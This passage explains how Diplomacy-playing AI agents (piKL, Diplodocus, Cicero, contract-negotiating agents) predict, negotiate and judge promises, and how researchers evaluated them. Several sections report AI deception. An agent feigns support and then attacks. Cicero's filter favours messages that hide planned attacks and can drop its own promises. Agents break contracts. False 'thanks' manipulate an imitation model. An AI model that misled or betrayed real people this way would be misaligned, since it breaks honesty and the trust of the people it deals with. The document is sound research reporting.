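3. It averages the new policy with those from all earlier iterations, and uses the average as its prediction in the next round.

Suppose the first iteration, with λ = 0.1, gives Italy a 35% chance of staying loyal. The program then predicts that Austria will guard its centres, which reduces the value of attacking to 0.2. The second iteration raises Italy's chance of staying loyal to 92%, and the average of the two is about 63%. As Bakhtin and colleagues note, the predictions eventually converge to an equilibrium in which each player maximises their payoff minus the penalty for unusual behaviour.

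Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on 226 human games that the networks had not seen. With λ = 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as accurately as the imitation network, and scored 1.4 times as much as that network when playing against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, it was both stronger and more accurate than equilibrium search without an anchor. In Diplomacy, unlike in chess, planning did not clearly improve predictions over imitation alone. The main benefit was strong play without much loss of accuracy. *DipLLM* (2025) uses a version of piKL's formula as the target for training a language model that chooses orders one unit at a time.

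### Why one lambda is not enough

Using a single λ assumes that every player is equally willing to depart from habit, but some people look for the best move every turn, while others keep an alliance long after it has stopped helping them. A single small λ also assigns far too low a probability to a player passing up a large gain. Suppose attacking Austria were worth a full point more than loyalty. With the same anchor, the chance of loyalty would be 0.02% at λ = 0.1 and 60% at λ = 1. If Italy is equally likely to be either kind of player, the chance is about 30%, which allows for a loyal ally who misses an opportunity.

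Diplodocus, the no-press agent, uses such a spread. On each iteration, it draws a λ for every player at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. It then uses the lowest value to choose its own orders, so it predicts a mixture of habit and calculation in others but relies mostly on calculation for its own orders. On the first turn, it uses higher values instead to produce more varied and human-looking openings.

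The researchers also used piKL during self-play, with the same human anchor throughout. This improved Diplodocus's evaluation of positions as well as its predictions. SearchBot evaluated a position as if everyone would go on to play like an imitation network, blunders included. It would therefore underrate a stalemate line, a defensive formation that can hold out indefinitely if its owners give exactly the right orders, because an imitation network will eventually make a mistake. Diplodocus instead learned from games in which players resembled people but made fewer mistakes.

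### Diplodocus against people

The tournament in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* had 200 games, each with one program and six people. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. Everyone was anonymous, and participants knew that one player in each game was a program but not which one. The researchers paid them by the hour rather than by result to discourage collusion. Players had five minutes per turn, and games ended at a random point, usually between 1909 and 1912 on the game's calendar.

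Four agents played 50 games each. Two were versions of Diplodocus, High and Low, with High trained to stay closer to human play. The others were DORA, which learned without human games, and a newly trained BRBot. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games, and adjusts for the strength of their opponents and the countries they were given.

| Participant | Rank | Average score (± one standard error) | Games |
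|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than anyone who played more than two games. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even better than BRBot, in this tournament. The difference between Diplodocus and BRBot was clearer in a separate test against a mixed group of programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. The tournament was also flawed because the contractor running it ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules allowed.

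Three expert players then reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed sharply about the details. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak. Some of the disagreement may be because each expert saw a different set of games, with only seven per agent.

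Their comments on signalling are more useful. One expert praised some of BRBot's signals but complained that it made friendly gestures to every power at once, which made them uninformative. Another thought that both versions of Diplodocus cooperated well and signalled alliances much as humans do. A third found Diplodocus-Low fairly cooperative but thought that Diplodocus-High made little effort, while the fourth saw Diplodocus-High cooperate very well in one game and rated Diplodocus-Low poor.

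### A signal followed by an attack

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop an agent for press Diplomacy, describes Diplodocus's style in more detail in *AI Finds A Way*. When Diplodocus played Germany, it often built a navy and tried to take Scandinavia, leaving its western border weak. Experienced players avoid this because fleets are little use for defending Germany, and the plan fails if France attacks. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they thought a Germany full of fleets was no threat to them. The plan depended on this restraint, but it is unclear whether Diplodocus's model specifically predicted it.

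In another game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre, which usually means war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to help Austrian units hold their positions. These supports had no tactical purpose, and Zijlstra took them as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack" on him.

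A person who did this would seem to have planned the deception, but Diplodocus could have made the same moves without planning to deceive. People often support a neighbour they have offended, so the anchor policy would favour those orders. Once Austria lowered its guard, the value of attacking rose, and an agent playing with a very low λ would attack. On the other hand, Diplodocus had learned from complete games which positions lead to good results, and it may have learned through self-play that reassuring a neighbour helps later. We can't tell from the moves alone which explanation is right.

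Zijlstra has since changed his play. When under attack, he is now quicker to push for areas that are easier to hold, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, instead of concentrating on his home centres. He still avoids the German opening, though he suspects it would improve his average, because he hates throwing away a game he could have done well in.

### Predicting what players do without knowing why

piKL gives each action a probability but does not give a reason for it. If it puts the chance that Italy will keep the peace at 77%, Italy might be grateful for earlier help, afraid of France or waiting for a better moment. Austria can choose this turn's orders without knowing which, since their expected value depends only on the probabilities. The reason becomes important when circumstances change. If France collapses, an Italy that kept the peace out of fear is free to attack, while a grateful Italy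 may stay loyal. A network could learn to predict this difference, but only if something in the position or the recent orders gives it away.

The experts noticed several weaknesses of this kind. One thought that DORA failed to allow for "vindictiveness over always playing best". As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to predict, wrongly, that Russia would not attack. A human anchor should help, because human play includes some revenge, but it doesn't give the program a record of who has a grudge against whom. Another expert found that Diplodocus-High often kept proposing an alliance to a player who had turned it down, and tried to side with players who were attacking it. Diplodocus-Low, by contrast, seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, and sometimes abandoned one before it could benefit.

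Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, found a similar limit in PHOLUS, their program for advising people during press games. Its suggestions come from Cicero, an agent that also uses piKL. PHOLUS helped beginners compete with experienced players, but when someone wanted an alliance, it sometimes recommended moves that the other power would see as hostile. It inferred what players might want to say from the orders they had entered, but it could not account for a broader aim, such as allying with Germany and defeating Austria first.

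## How Cicero reads intentions from conversation and plans with them

Programs negotiated in Diplomacy decades before they could do so in ordinary English. *Diplomat, an agent in a multi agent environment* (Kraus and Lehmann, 1988) described Diplomat, a program that made proposals to other powers, evaluated the ones it received, and could explain its goals to a possible ally or hide them. *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (Kraus and Lehmann, 1995) reported that Diplomat consistently played better than people. *DarkBlade* (Ribeiro, Mariano and Seabra Lopes, 2009) describes a later program from Bordeaux that kept a "friendliness matrix". This was a simple model of hidden intentions, with one number for each pair of players that recorded how much one would have to gain before it was likely to stab the other.

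Most of these programs exchanged structured messages instead of sentences. DAIDE, a system that lets hobbyists' programs play each other, has a negotiating language with numbered levels, which Norman explains in *The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) Project*. At level 0 programs are silent, at level 10 they can propose peace or an alliance, and at level 20 they can discuss specific moves. Level 130 covers most of what a player could say about the game in English. In 2009, Ribeiro and colleagues found that few programs used even level 10.

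In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced Cicero, which Meta built to negotiate with people in free-form English. They call it the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in Diplomacy. That is hard to reconcile with the 1995 report on Diplomat, unless they mean only games with unrestricted conversation.

Cicero is no longer the only program that can play press Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose language models play it without extra training. Cicero is still worth studying in detail because it has separate parts for predicting what players will do, choosing moves and writing messages, so one can trace how another player's remark changes a prediction.

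Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) divides the work of producing a message into four steps:

1. From the board and the conversations so far, Cicero makes a first prediction of everyone's orders.
2. It refines the prediction by planning, then picks orders for itself and for the player it is writing to.
3. A language model writes several candidate messages that fit those orders.
4. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give too much away.

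Cicero updates its plan every time it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it plays the orders it settled on last.

The researchers use the term *intent* for the orders chosen in the second step, which are the planned orders for the speaker and the listener. The model conditions each message on an intent. An intent contains no motives, so it can represent "Italy supports Austria into Bohemia" but not "Italy supports Austria because it is afraid of France".

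### Teaching a language model to discuss a plan

The researchers had records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy, including 40,408 in which players had exchanged a total of 12.9 million messages. They started with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text and trained it further to predict the next message a player sent. Its input included the earlier messages, the position, recent orders and the player's rating on a scale of one to five. During play, the researchers always set the rating to five so that the model would imitate roughly the best fifth of players.

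A model trained only in this way sounds like a Diplomacy player, but it might ask for help with a move that Cicero doesn't plan to make. The researchers therefore wanted to include a plan in the model's input. To learn how messages relate to plans, the model needed a plan for every message in the training data, but players hadn't recorded theirs.

The orders the players gave at the end of the turn are an obvious substitute, but they are often wrong because the player may have been lying or may have changed plans after sending the message. In one of the paper's examples, England asks whether France wants the fleet in the North Sea to support its army in Belgium. France says no, because the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. If the researchers had attached the final orders to England's first question, the model would have learned that players who plan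 to support an attack on Holland offer to help defend Belgium.

Cicero's developers trained a second model to predict two players' orders from their conversation. When labelling a message, the model saw the conversation only up to that message, so it estimated what the two players would do if they stopped talking there. To make the model treat the latest proposal as settled, the developers added an invented exchange in which each player tells the other "I've entered those orders".

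They also tried to keep lies out of this second model's training data. Nobody had marked which messages were lies, so for each turn they used a language model to estimate how likely a player was to begin the next one with something like "you lied to me last turn". They then removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). This method probably can't distinguish a lie from an honest change of plan, but that hardly matters here, because in both cases the orders are a poor guide to what the messages meant.

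To test the labels, the researchers marked 194 messages by hand with the orders each message referred to. In the simplest version, the model's predictions included those orders 77% of the time. Starting from a model that had already learned to write Diplomacy messages raised this to 87%. Adding the invented agreement raised it to 93%, and removing the suspicious turns raised it to 97%.

The language model could then learn from messages paired with plausible plans, and during play Cicero's planner supplies the plan. The paper shows what the model writes for England in one position under three plans. If England plans to land in Belgium with French help, the model writes to France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" If England plans to help France take Belgium, the model writes an offer of support. The third plan includes an aggressive move against Russia in the Barents Sea. The model writes to Germany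 about the move, but its message to Russia only asks whether Russia would mind an English army in Norway. Russia receives exactly the same question under the plan to help France, which doesn't include the attack. A message can therefore be consistent with a plan and still omit what the listener would most want to know.

Two expert players, both members of the research team, rated messages written for 126 positions from human games. They had picked the positions for being interesting, and did not know which version of the model had written each message. These are the results before filtering:

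| Information given to the model | Consistent with the position | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and position | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, position and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Giving the model the board position did most to prevent mistakes about the board. Adding the intent cut the share of messages that didn't fit the plan from 17% to 7%. About one message in eight was still inconsistent with the position. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game in the league described below, or roughly 20 to each opponent. At that rate, each opponent would have received two or three such messages per game without filtering.

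### How a message changes a prediction

Cicero predicts other players' moves with piKL. In no-press play, the human-like anchor policy depends on the position and recent orders, but in Cicero it also depends on the conversation. To get this policy, the researchers trained a model on human games to predict the players' orders from the board and from the messages that one player had sent and received. When Cicero plans its moves, other players' messages affect its predictions by changing the anchor.

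In the earlier example, the anchor gave Italy an 80% chance of staying loyal to Austria, and attacking was worth 0.5 to Italy compared with 0.3 for loyalty. With λ = 0.1, piKL put the chance of loyalty at 35%. Suppose Italy now sends a detailed and friendly message, and people who write such messages in similar positions stay loyal 95% of the time. If the values stay the same, the new weights are

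- keep the alliance: 0.95 × exp(3) = 19.1
- attack: 0.05 × exp(5) = 7.4

and the predicted chance of loyalty is 19.1 / 26.5, or 72%. The message has doubled it.

It is easier to see how promises and temptation interact by using odds:

odds of loyalty = odds under the anchor ÷ exp(gain from attacking / λ).

The message raises the odds of loyalty under the anchor from 4:1 to 19:1, which multiplies the final odds by 4.75 regardless of the stakes. The gain of 0.2 from attacking divides the final odds by about 7.4. A gain of 0.5 would divide them by 148, and the same message would then raise the predicted chance of loyalty only from 3% to 11%. Reassuring messages therefore change the prediction less when Italy has much to gain from betrayal.

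Cicero needs this kind of scepticism because, according to Bakhtin and colleagues, it doesn't explicitly predict whether a message is deceptive. It predicts only what the sender will do, based on what people do after similar messages and on whether another action would benefit the sender more. Like Diplodocus, it allows for different kinds of people by using a range of λ values, here six from 0.001 to 0.3 before some adjustments for the position.

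The paper illustrates the effect with a war between England and France, in which Cicero plays France. Both would benefit from ending the war, and Cicero has just asked England, "Do you want to call this fight off?" The researchers gave Cicero three different replies from England.

| England's reply | What Cicero predicts or concludes | Cicero's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic | England will withdraw to the North Sea, with a probability of 85% | Withdraw the fleet and start moving armies away from the coast |
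| Refuses, because France has been fighting all game and might stab again | England will attack, with a probability of about 90% | Attack Edinburgh with the fleet and keep the armies on the coast |
| Agrees to leave the Channel if French armies also leave Kiel and Holland | Leaving both centres would make France too vulnerable | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies on the coast |

England's second reply doesn't threaten an attack, but Cicero predicts one, presumably because people who say they can't trust a neighbour often go on fighting. The third reply is friendlier, but the planner rejects the part of the proposal that would expose French centres. It can do this without deciding whether England is lying, since the French armies would be badly placed if England chose to attack. The researchers picked this example to explain the design, so it doesn't show how often Cicero responds this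 sensibly.

### The danger of believing false thanks

Without planning, a model trained to imitate people is easy to fool. Brown and colleagues tested an imitation model in a position where it gave England a 94% chance of convoying an army to Norway. They then added a message from Russia: "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had made no such agreement, but the model now gave England an 85% chance of convoying the army to Belgium.

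The researchers think this happened because people normally send such thanks only after a real agreement. The model had learned that the thanks and the move go together, but not that the agreement causes both. An opponent who discovered this could control the model's moves by thanking it for things it had never promised to do.

Cicero chooses its own orders by finding the action a with the highest value of

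u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a),

where u(a) is the action's expected score against the predicted orders of the other players, and τ(a) is its probability under the anchor. Suppose Russia's message left Norway with a probability of 5% and Belgium with 85%. The second term would then favour Belgium by 0.003 × ln(0.85 / 0.05), or about 0.0085. Cicero would still go to Norway if that improved its expected score by more than 0.0085, on a scale where the average player gets 0.143. The false thanks would therefore affect only a fairly close decision.

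### Planning around private conversations

In no-press Diplomacy, everyone has the same evidence about everyone else, so a program can run piKL for all seven players at once. Private messages make this joint calculation misleading. If Cicero, playing Italy, privately tells Austria that it will move to Venice, the calculation would let France respond to a plan it has never heard about.

Cicero avoids this by making a separate calculation for each of the other six players. In each one, it works out an anchor for itself and that player from their conversation, then runs piKL for the two of them. For the remaining five players, it uses a policy learned through self-play, which doesn't take messages as input. Each calculation runs for 256 rounds.

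The results don't show which other players have made deals with each other. France and Germany, for example, may have agreed on an attack in a conversation that Cicero can't see. To allow for this, Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and gives more weight to those that fit together the way people's orders usually do.

In an invented example, France will move to either Ruhr or Munich, and Germany will support a move to one of them. Cicero's conversation with France suggests an 80% chance of Ruhr, but Germany has revealed nothing, so Cicero starts with 50% for each German option. In the self-play policy, France and Germany each choose the two provinces equally often, and they choose the same one 90% of the time. Each matching pair therefore has a probability of 45%, compared with 25% if they chose independently, so its weight is 45 / 25 = 1.8. Each mismatched pair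 has a probability of 5%, so its weight is 5 / 25 = 0.2.

| France moves to | Germany supports a move to | Separate predictions | Weight | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 40% | 1.8 | 72% |
| Ruhr | Munich | 40% | 0.2 | 8% |
| Munich | Ruhr | 10% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Munich | Munich | 10% | 1.8 | 18% |

Germany has told Cicero nothing, but what France said is also evidence about its ally, so the predicted chance that Germany will support a move to Ruhr rises from 50% to 74%.

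The self-play policy learned these patterns without simulating conversations, which would have taken far too much computation. The researchers kept the policy close to a model of how people's orders combine across all seven countries. Players in the recorded games had often made deals before writing their orders, so the orders reflect those deals even when the model isn't given the messages.

Cicero also learned to estimate the value of positions through self-play. In simulated games against six copies of an agent that imitated people, it scored 32.0% with these estimates and 25.8% with estimates learned only from human games.

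### From a plan to a message

After choosing its own orders, Cicero uses them as its half of the intent, so it bases each message on what it currently plans to do. Bakhtin and colleagues say this makes Cicero as honest as possible and helps it coordinate, but can also reveal a planned attack to the victim.

For the listener's half, Cicero looks for orders that the listener might give and that a person could plausibly suggest at that point in the conversation. It checks the first condition with piKL and the second with a model that imitates what people talk about. To pass each check, a set of orders must be at least a tenth as likely as the most likely set. Of the sets that pass both, Cicero picks the one best for itself.

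Suppose Cicero is playing Austria and estimates a 50% chance that Italy's army will hold, 30% that it will support Austria into Bohemia, 19% that it will attack Vienna and 1% that Italy will let Austria have Venice. Austria would gain most from getting Venice, but 1% is below the 5% threshold. Of the things Italy might realistically do, supporting Austria into Bohemia is best for Austria, so Cicero asks for that if people commonly make that kind of request.

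Cicero also has to decide when to write. A model that copied the average player would write too little, since the top 5% of players on the site send almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average. The researchers added rules that made Cicero try to write to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two years of the game. After that, it tried to contact a player whenever its plan involved one of them supporting the other, or both attacking the same opponent.

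### Filtering out nonsense, contradictions and leaks

The language model still made many mistakes, so the researchers put its messages through a series of filters. These included sixteen classifiers for detecting nonsense, trained to distinguish real messages from damaged ones. The team damaged messages by, for example, changing "Move to Paris" to "Move to Picardy", or having a model fill in missing words without seeing the board. During the games described below, the classifiers rejected 53% of the messages they checked. In tests, the median message length fell by only 7%, although a strict filter might be expected to let through mainly short, bland replies.

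A second filter checked whether a message would make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In a test, it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, but this figure is very rough because the test set contained only 20 such messages. The filter also rejected 24% of the other messages.

The third filter deals with leaks. If Cicero plans to attack Germany, a message that hints at this should lead Germany to defend itself, making the attack less valuable. For each candidate message, Cicero predicts how the listener's orders would change and recalculates the value of its own plan. When the choice of message makes enough difference to that value, Cicero takes eight candidates, removes the three with the lowest values and chooses at random from the remaining messages that passed the other filters. Expert players who had a preference chose the accepted message over the rejected one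 62% of the time. The filter has no rule against misleading the listener, so it can favour a friendly message that leaves out the attack.

Some errors got through. In a test game, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move an army from Apulia to Venice, but later told Italy that it was "not a fan" of the move. The researcher playing Italy complained, "You suggested I move to Venice!"

### Forty games against people

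Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after the game year 1908 if nobody had won. The scoring was the same as in the no-press experiments. Cicero sent 5,277 messages and had an average score of 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%.

The comparison slightly overstates Cicero's lead, because the scores in each game add up to 100% and Cicero's gains lowered its opponents' average. Cicero scored about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%, which is still a strong result over 40 games. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. The person ahead of it averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Cicero also came first among 21 participants in an eight-game tournament within the league.

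The site told its users that it took part in AI research, but the researchers did not tell Cicero's opponents that they were playing against a program. They wanted to see whether it could pass as a person, and they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In earlier no-press experiments, some people had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. After the league games, the researchers told all the players about Cicero and asked for permission to publish their conversations. One player had said in a post-game chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but no messages during the games suggested that anyone had noticed.

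The five-minute turns probably helped Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure made people less suspicious of its mistakes, and that longer negotiations would be harder for it. Players also had very little time to question each other about complicated plans.

It is hard to tell how much the conversations contributed to the result. Brown and colleagues counted how often one player's support order matched another's move, and found that Cicero took part in 2.6 such matches per game. With the orders Cicero would have given before any discussion that turn, there would have been only 2.1. Its conversations therefore seem to have improved its coordination, although its human opponents managed 3.5.

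The evidence for intents is weaker. Intents clearly improved the experts' ratings of the messages, but they didn't improve Cicero's scores in simulated games. Against six imitation agents, Cicero scored 32.0% with intents and 35.5% without intents or filters. The version without intents or filters sent more messages, and imitation agents respond well to friendly messages almost regardless of content. When Cicero sent about four times as many messages, its score rose to 50.4%. Against six copies of Cicero, removing intents and filters made no clear difference (14.5% without them, 14.3% with them). The researchers concluded that games between programs are a poor test of dialogue. They didn't run a version without intents in the league, so we don't know how much difference intents made against people.

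### Promises that last longer than a turn

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero relates messages only to the current turn's orders. It doesn't plan how its words will affect a relationship over the rest of the game. It also can't deliberately use a message to find something out, because an intent contains orders and can't represent a question or an explanation.

The part of Cicero that evaluates positions takes the board and recent orders as input, but no messages. It can learn that attacking a neighbour often leads to retaliation. However, if the moves are the same, it gives the same value to an attack that broke a promise as to one that didn't, although people who have just heard the promise may see a large difference. Cicero also keeps no separate record of who has deceived it. The anchor model may still infer from earlier messages and orders that a player is unreliable, but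 only while they fit within its limited input.

In a sample negotiation from Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero*, Cicero plays Germany and wants France to give back Munich and leave Holland alone. France says it will leave Munich if it can have Liverpool and Germany doesn't attack London. Cicero agrees, and France promises to withdraw in the autumn.

Cicero's planner doesn't look that far ahead. When Cicero writes about later turns, an imitation model fills in the future orders. By the autumn, its promise about London will affect its own choice mainly through the anchor. The anchor's weight is only 0.003, which protects Cicero from false thanks but also makes it easy for Cicero to abandon its own promises. Suppose people who had made such a promise would keep it 90% of the time and attack London 1% of the time. The anchor would then favour keeping the promise by 0.003 × ln 90, or about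 0.0135. Cicero would attack London if doing so improved its expected score by more than that.

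## Judging whether a promise will be kept

A player can judge whether a promise will be kept by considering what the speaker would gain by breaking it, how much the speaker would suffer for it later, and any clues in the wording. Researchers have studied all three in Diplomacy and found that wording alone is a weak guide.

### When cheap talk is worth believing

How much a listener can learn from cheap talk depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. Farrell and Rabin reject the common views that nobody should ever believe cheap talk and that it generally leads people to an efficient outcome.

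Suppose Turkey threatens Austria, and only Austria knows how serious the threat is. It is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 10. Italy wants to send exactly as much help as the threat requires. Austria wants 1 more than that, but no more, because Italian armies on its land are also a danger. If Italy believed Austria's figures, Austria would overstate the threat by 1. Italy would then start subtracting 1, Austria would exaggerate more, and exact figures would soon be useless.

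A vaguer message can still work. In the model from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the informed player in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. This example allows two ranges. Austria calls a threat below 3 "minor" and anything higher "serious", and Italy sends help equal to the average for that range, 1.5 or 6.5. The table shows the gap between the help Austria wants and the help it gets with each answer.

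| Actual threat | Help Austria wants | Gap if Austria says "minor" | Gap if Austria says "serious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | **0.5** | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 | **1.5** | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.5 | **1.5** |
| 8 | 9 | 7.5 | **2.5** |

The honest answer leaves the smaller gap in every row. Austria would still like to exaggerate a little, but it can only exaggerate a lot. If Austria wanted 2.5 more than Italy did, the "minor" range would disappear, and Italy would learn nothing from Austria's messages.

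A promise is about the speaker's own future choice, so the listener also has to judge whether the speaker will still want to keep it once the listener relies on it. Suppose Italy promises to support an Austrian attack on Turkey. The payoffs below are in supply centres, and Italy's depend on whether Turkey also threatens Italy.

| Austria | Italy | Austria's payoff | Italy's payoff if Turkey threatens it | Italy's payoff if Turkey doesn't |
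|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks Turkey | Gives support | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacks Turkey | Attacks Vienna | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| Guards Vienna | Gives support | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guards Vienna | Attacks Vienna | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If Turkey threatens both Italy and Austria, Italy gains more from keeping its promise than from taking Vienna, because it needs Austria as a shield. Economists call such a promise self-committing, because the speaker wants to keep it if the listener believes it. If Turkey is no threat to Italy, Austria has much less reason to trust the same promise, since Italy can gain 3 instead of 2 by breaking it if Austria believes it.

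Even a self-committing promise doesn't reveal what Italy has decided. If Italy had unwisely decided to attack, it would still want Austria to believe the promise, because attacking would then get it 1 instead of −1. Austria's confidence therefore has to come from what it knows about Italy's interests. Character may also matter, since Farrell and Rabin suspect that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

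### Contracts, deviators and punishment

The table leaves out what Austria might do to Italy afterwards. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied how much difference retaliation makes. They took the no-press agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained and gave them a way to agree on contracts for the next turn. The agents didn't use English. They negotiated under one of two protocols:

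- **Mutual Proposal.** Two agents can agree only to keep the peace. Neither may then move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold one of its supply centres, or help anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect if both agents propose it.
- **Propose-Choose.** Each agent can offer every other agent a contract that lists all the orders the two of them will give. Each then chooses one contract from those it has offered or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same one.

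An agent judges a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it and estimating each player's chance of winning. Under Mutual Proposal, it offers peace if peace would raise its own chance. Under Propose-Choose, it looks for the contract with the largest product of the two sides' gains, known as the Nash bargaining solution. It measures these gains against what each side could get without the deal, including by making a deal with someone else. Suppose one contract would raise Austria's chance of winning by 4 percentage points and Italy's by 1, while another would raise both by 2.5. The products are 4 and 6.25, so the agent prefers the second contract, which Italy is also more likely to accept.

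When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that couldn't. Under the peace protocol, they won up to 56% more often. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game.

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their contracts, and tested several ways of doing so and of responding.

| Agent | Behaviour after agreeing to a contract | Result |
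|---|---|---|
| Simple Deviator | Chooses orders as if it had no contract | Clearly beats agents that always keep contracts |
| Conditional Deviator | Assumes its partner will keep the contract and looks for the most profitable response | Wins two to three times as often as agents that always keep contracts |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps the contract, but makes no more deals with a partner that breaks one | Greatly reduces or removes the Conditional Deviator's advantage |
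| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps the contract, but tries to stop a partner that breaks one from winning | Wins much more often than Conditional Deviators when it outnumbers them |

After another player (the deviator) breaks a contract, a Sanctioning Agent chooses the orders that maximise its own chance of winning minus the deviator's. Suppose one set of orders would give it a 20% chance and the deviator 25%, while another would give it 17% and the deviator 12%. The differences are −5 and +5 points, so it chooses the second set, giving up 3 points to punish the deviator. It keeps choosing orders this way for the rest of the game. If nobody breaks a contract, it plays like an ordinary negotiator and keeps all the benefits of cooperation.

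The researchers also tuned an agent, the Learned Deviator, to exploit this defence. It keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate much. It won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents under the peace protocol, and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. Over all its games, it kept at least 99.7% of its contracts. Under the peace protocol, games in which it broke a contract lasted 101 turns on average, and it broke the contract around turn 82. It won 53% of those games.

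Punishment therefore made the agents' agreements almost entirely reliable, but an agent that had kept nearly all of its agreements would still break one when the moment was right. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players sometimes do the same. Late in a game, a long history of kept promises is weaker evidence than it seems, and an ally should give more weight to whether it could still retaliate against a betrayal.

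Punishment also worked under unusually favourable conditions, because a contract listed exactly what each side could do and an agent could always tell whether its partner had broken it. Between people, a promise may be vague and a breach may be a mistake. Punishing also sets back the agent that does it, which gives Sanctioning Agents a reason to stop. The researchers found that a population of them was only close to an equilibrium.

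### Talk between language models

Language models can make promises in plain English. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play simple games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every round. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player always scores more in a given round by defecting but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect, messages raised cooperation from 58.6% to 82.1% of choices and mutual cooperation from 42.2% to 72.3% of rounds.

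The size of the effect varied widely. Cooperation rose from 43.7% to 90.5% for Qwen 2.5, but only from 70.5% to 79.8% for Falcon 3.

Messages may have raised cooperation by making the models' choices more consistent, rather than by helping them trust each other. The models also played Harmony, a game in which cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does, so trust is unnecessary. Messages still raised cooperation there by 19 percentage points, almost as much as the 23 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without messages, 80% of the Qwen agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma switched between cooperating and defecting after every round. Averaged over all the models and games, messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9%.

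Even irrelevant messages had some of this steadying effect. When Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with Qwen, the partner's latest message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points, and unrelated text, such as "The sky is blue", reduced it by 7.4. The messages clearly changed behaviour, but much of the change may have come from making erratic models more consistent. Larger models may not have the same problem.

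### Looking for betrayal in the wording

People who plan to betray an ally may give themselves away in what they write. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which Germany offered Austria a joint plan. Austria replied, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through", thanked Germany and then invaded it.

Niculae and colleagues collected 145,000 messages from 249 Diplomacy games on two websites, where a season lasted nine days on average. They treated two players as friends if each had supported the other's units and the friendship had lasted at least three seasons. They counted a betrayal when a friendship ended in at least two hostile acts, such as invasions. They matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length from a similar stage of a game. Their published data contain 500 sequences of play between allies,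 half of which end in betrayal.

Niculae and colleagues' software measured features such as politeness, positive sentiment and words about future plans, only in messages sent before the last friendly act. Future betrayers were more positive than players in lasting friendships, and they used fewer planning words than their victims did. The researchers suggest that betrayers may be overcompensating for what they are about to do.

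These differences were real but small. A statistical model that used them to classify each season as part of a doomed or lasting friendship was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing "lasting".

A second model covered only friendships that ended in betrayal and was meant to give a warning in the last season before the final friendly act. Its F1 score was 0.31. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines *precision*, the share of warnings that are correct, with *recall*, the share of real cases that get a warning. Only 14% of the seasons called for a warning, so a program that gave one every season would have scored about 0.25.

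Politeness was especially hard to interpret. Over a whole friendship, the future betrayer was, if anything, more polite than the victim, but as the betrayal approached, the betrayer became less polite and the victim became more polite.

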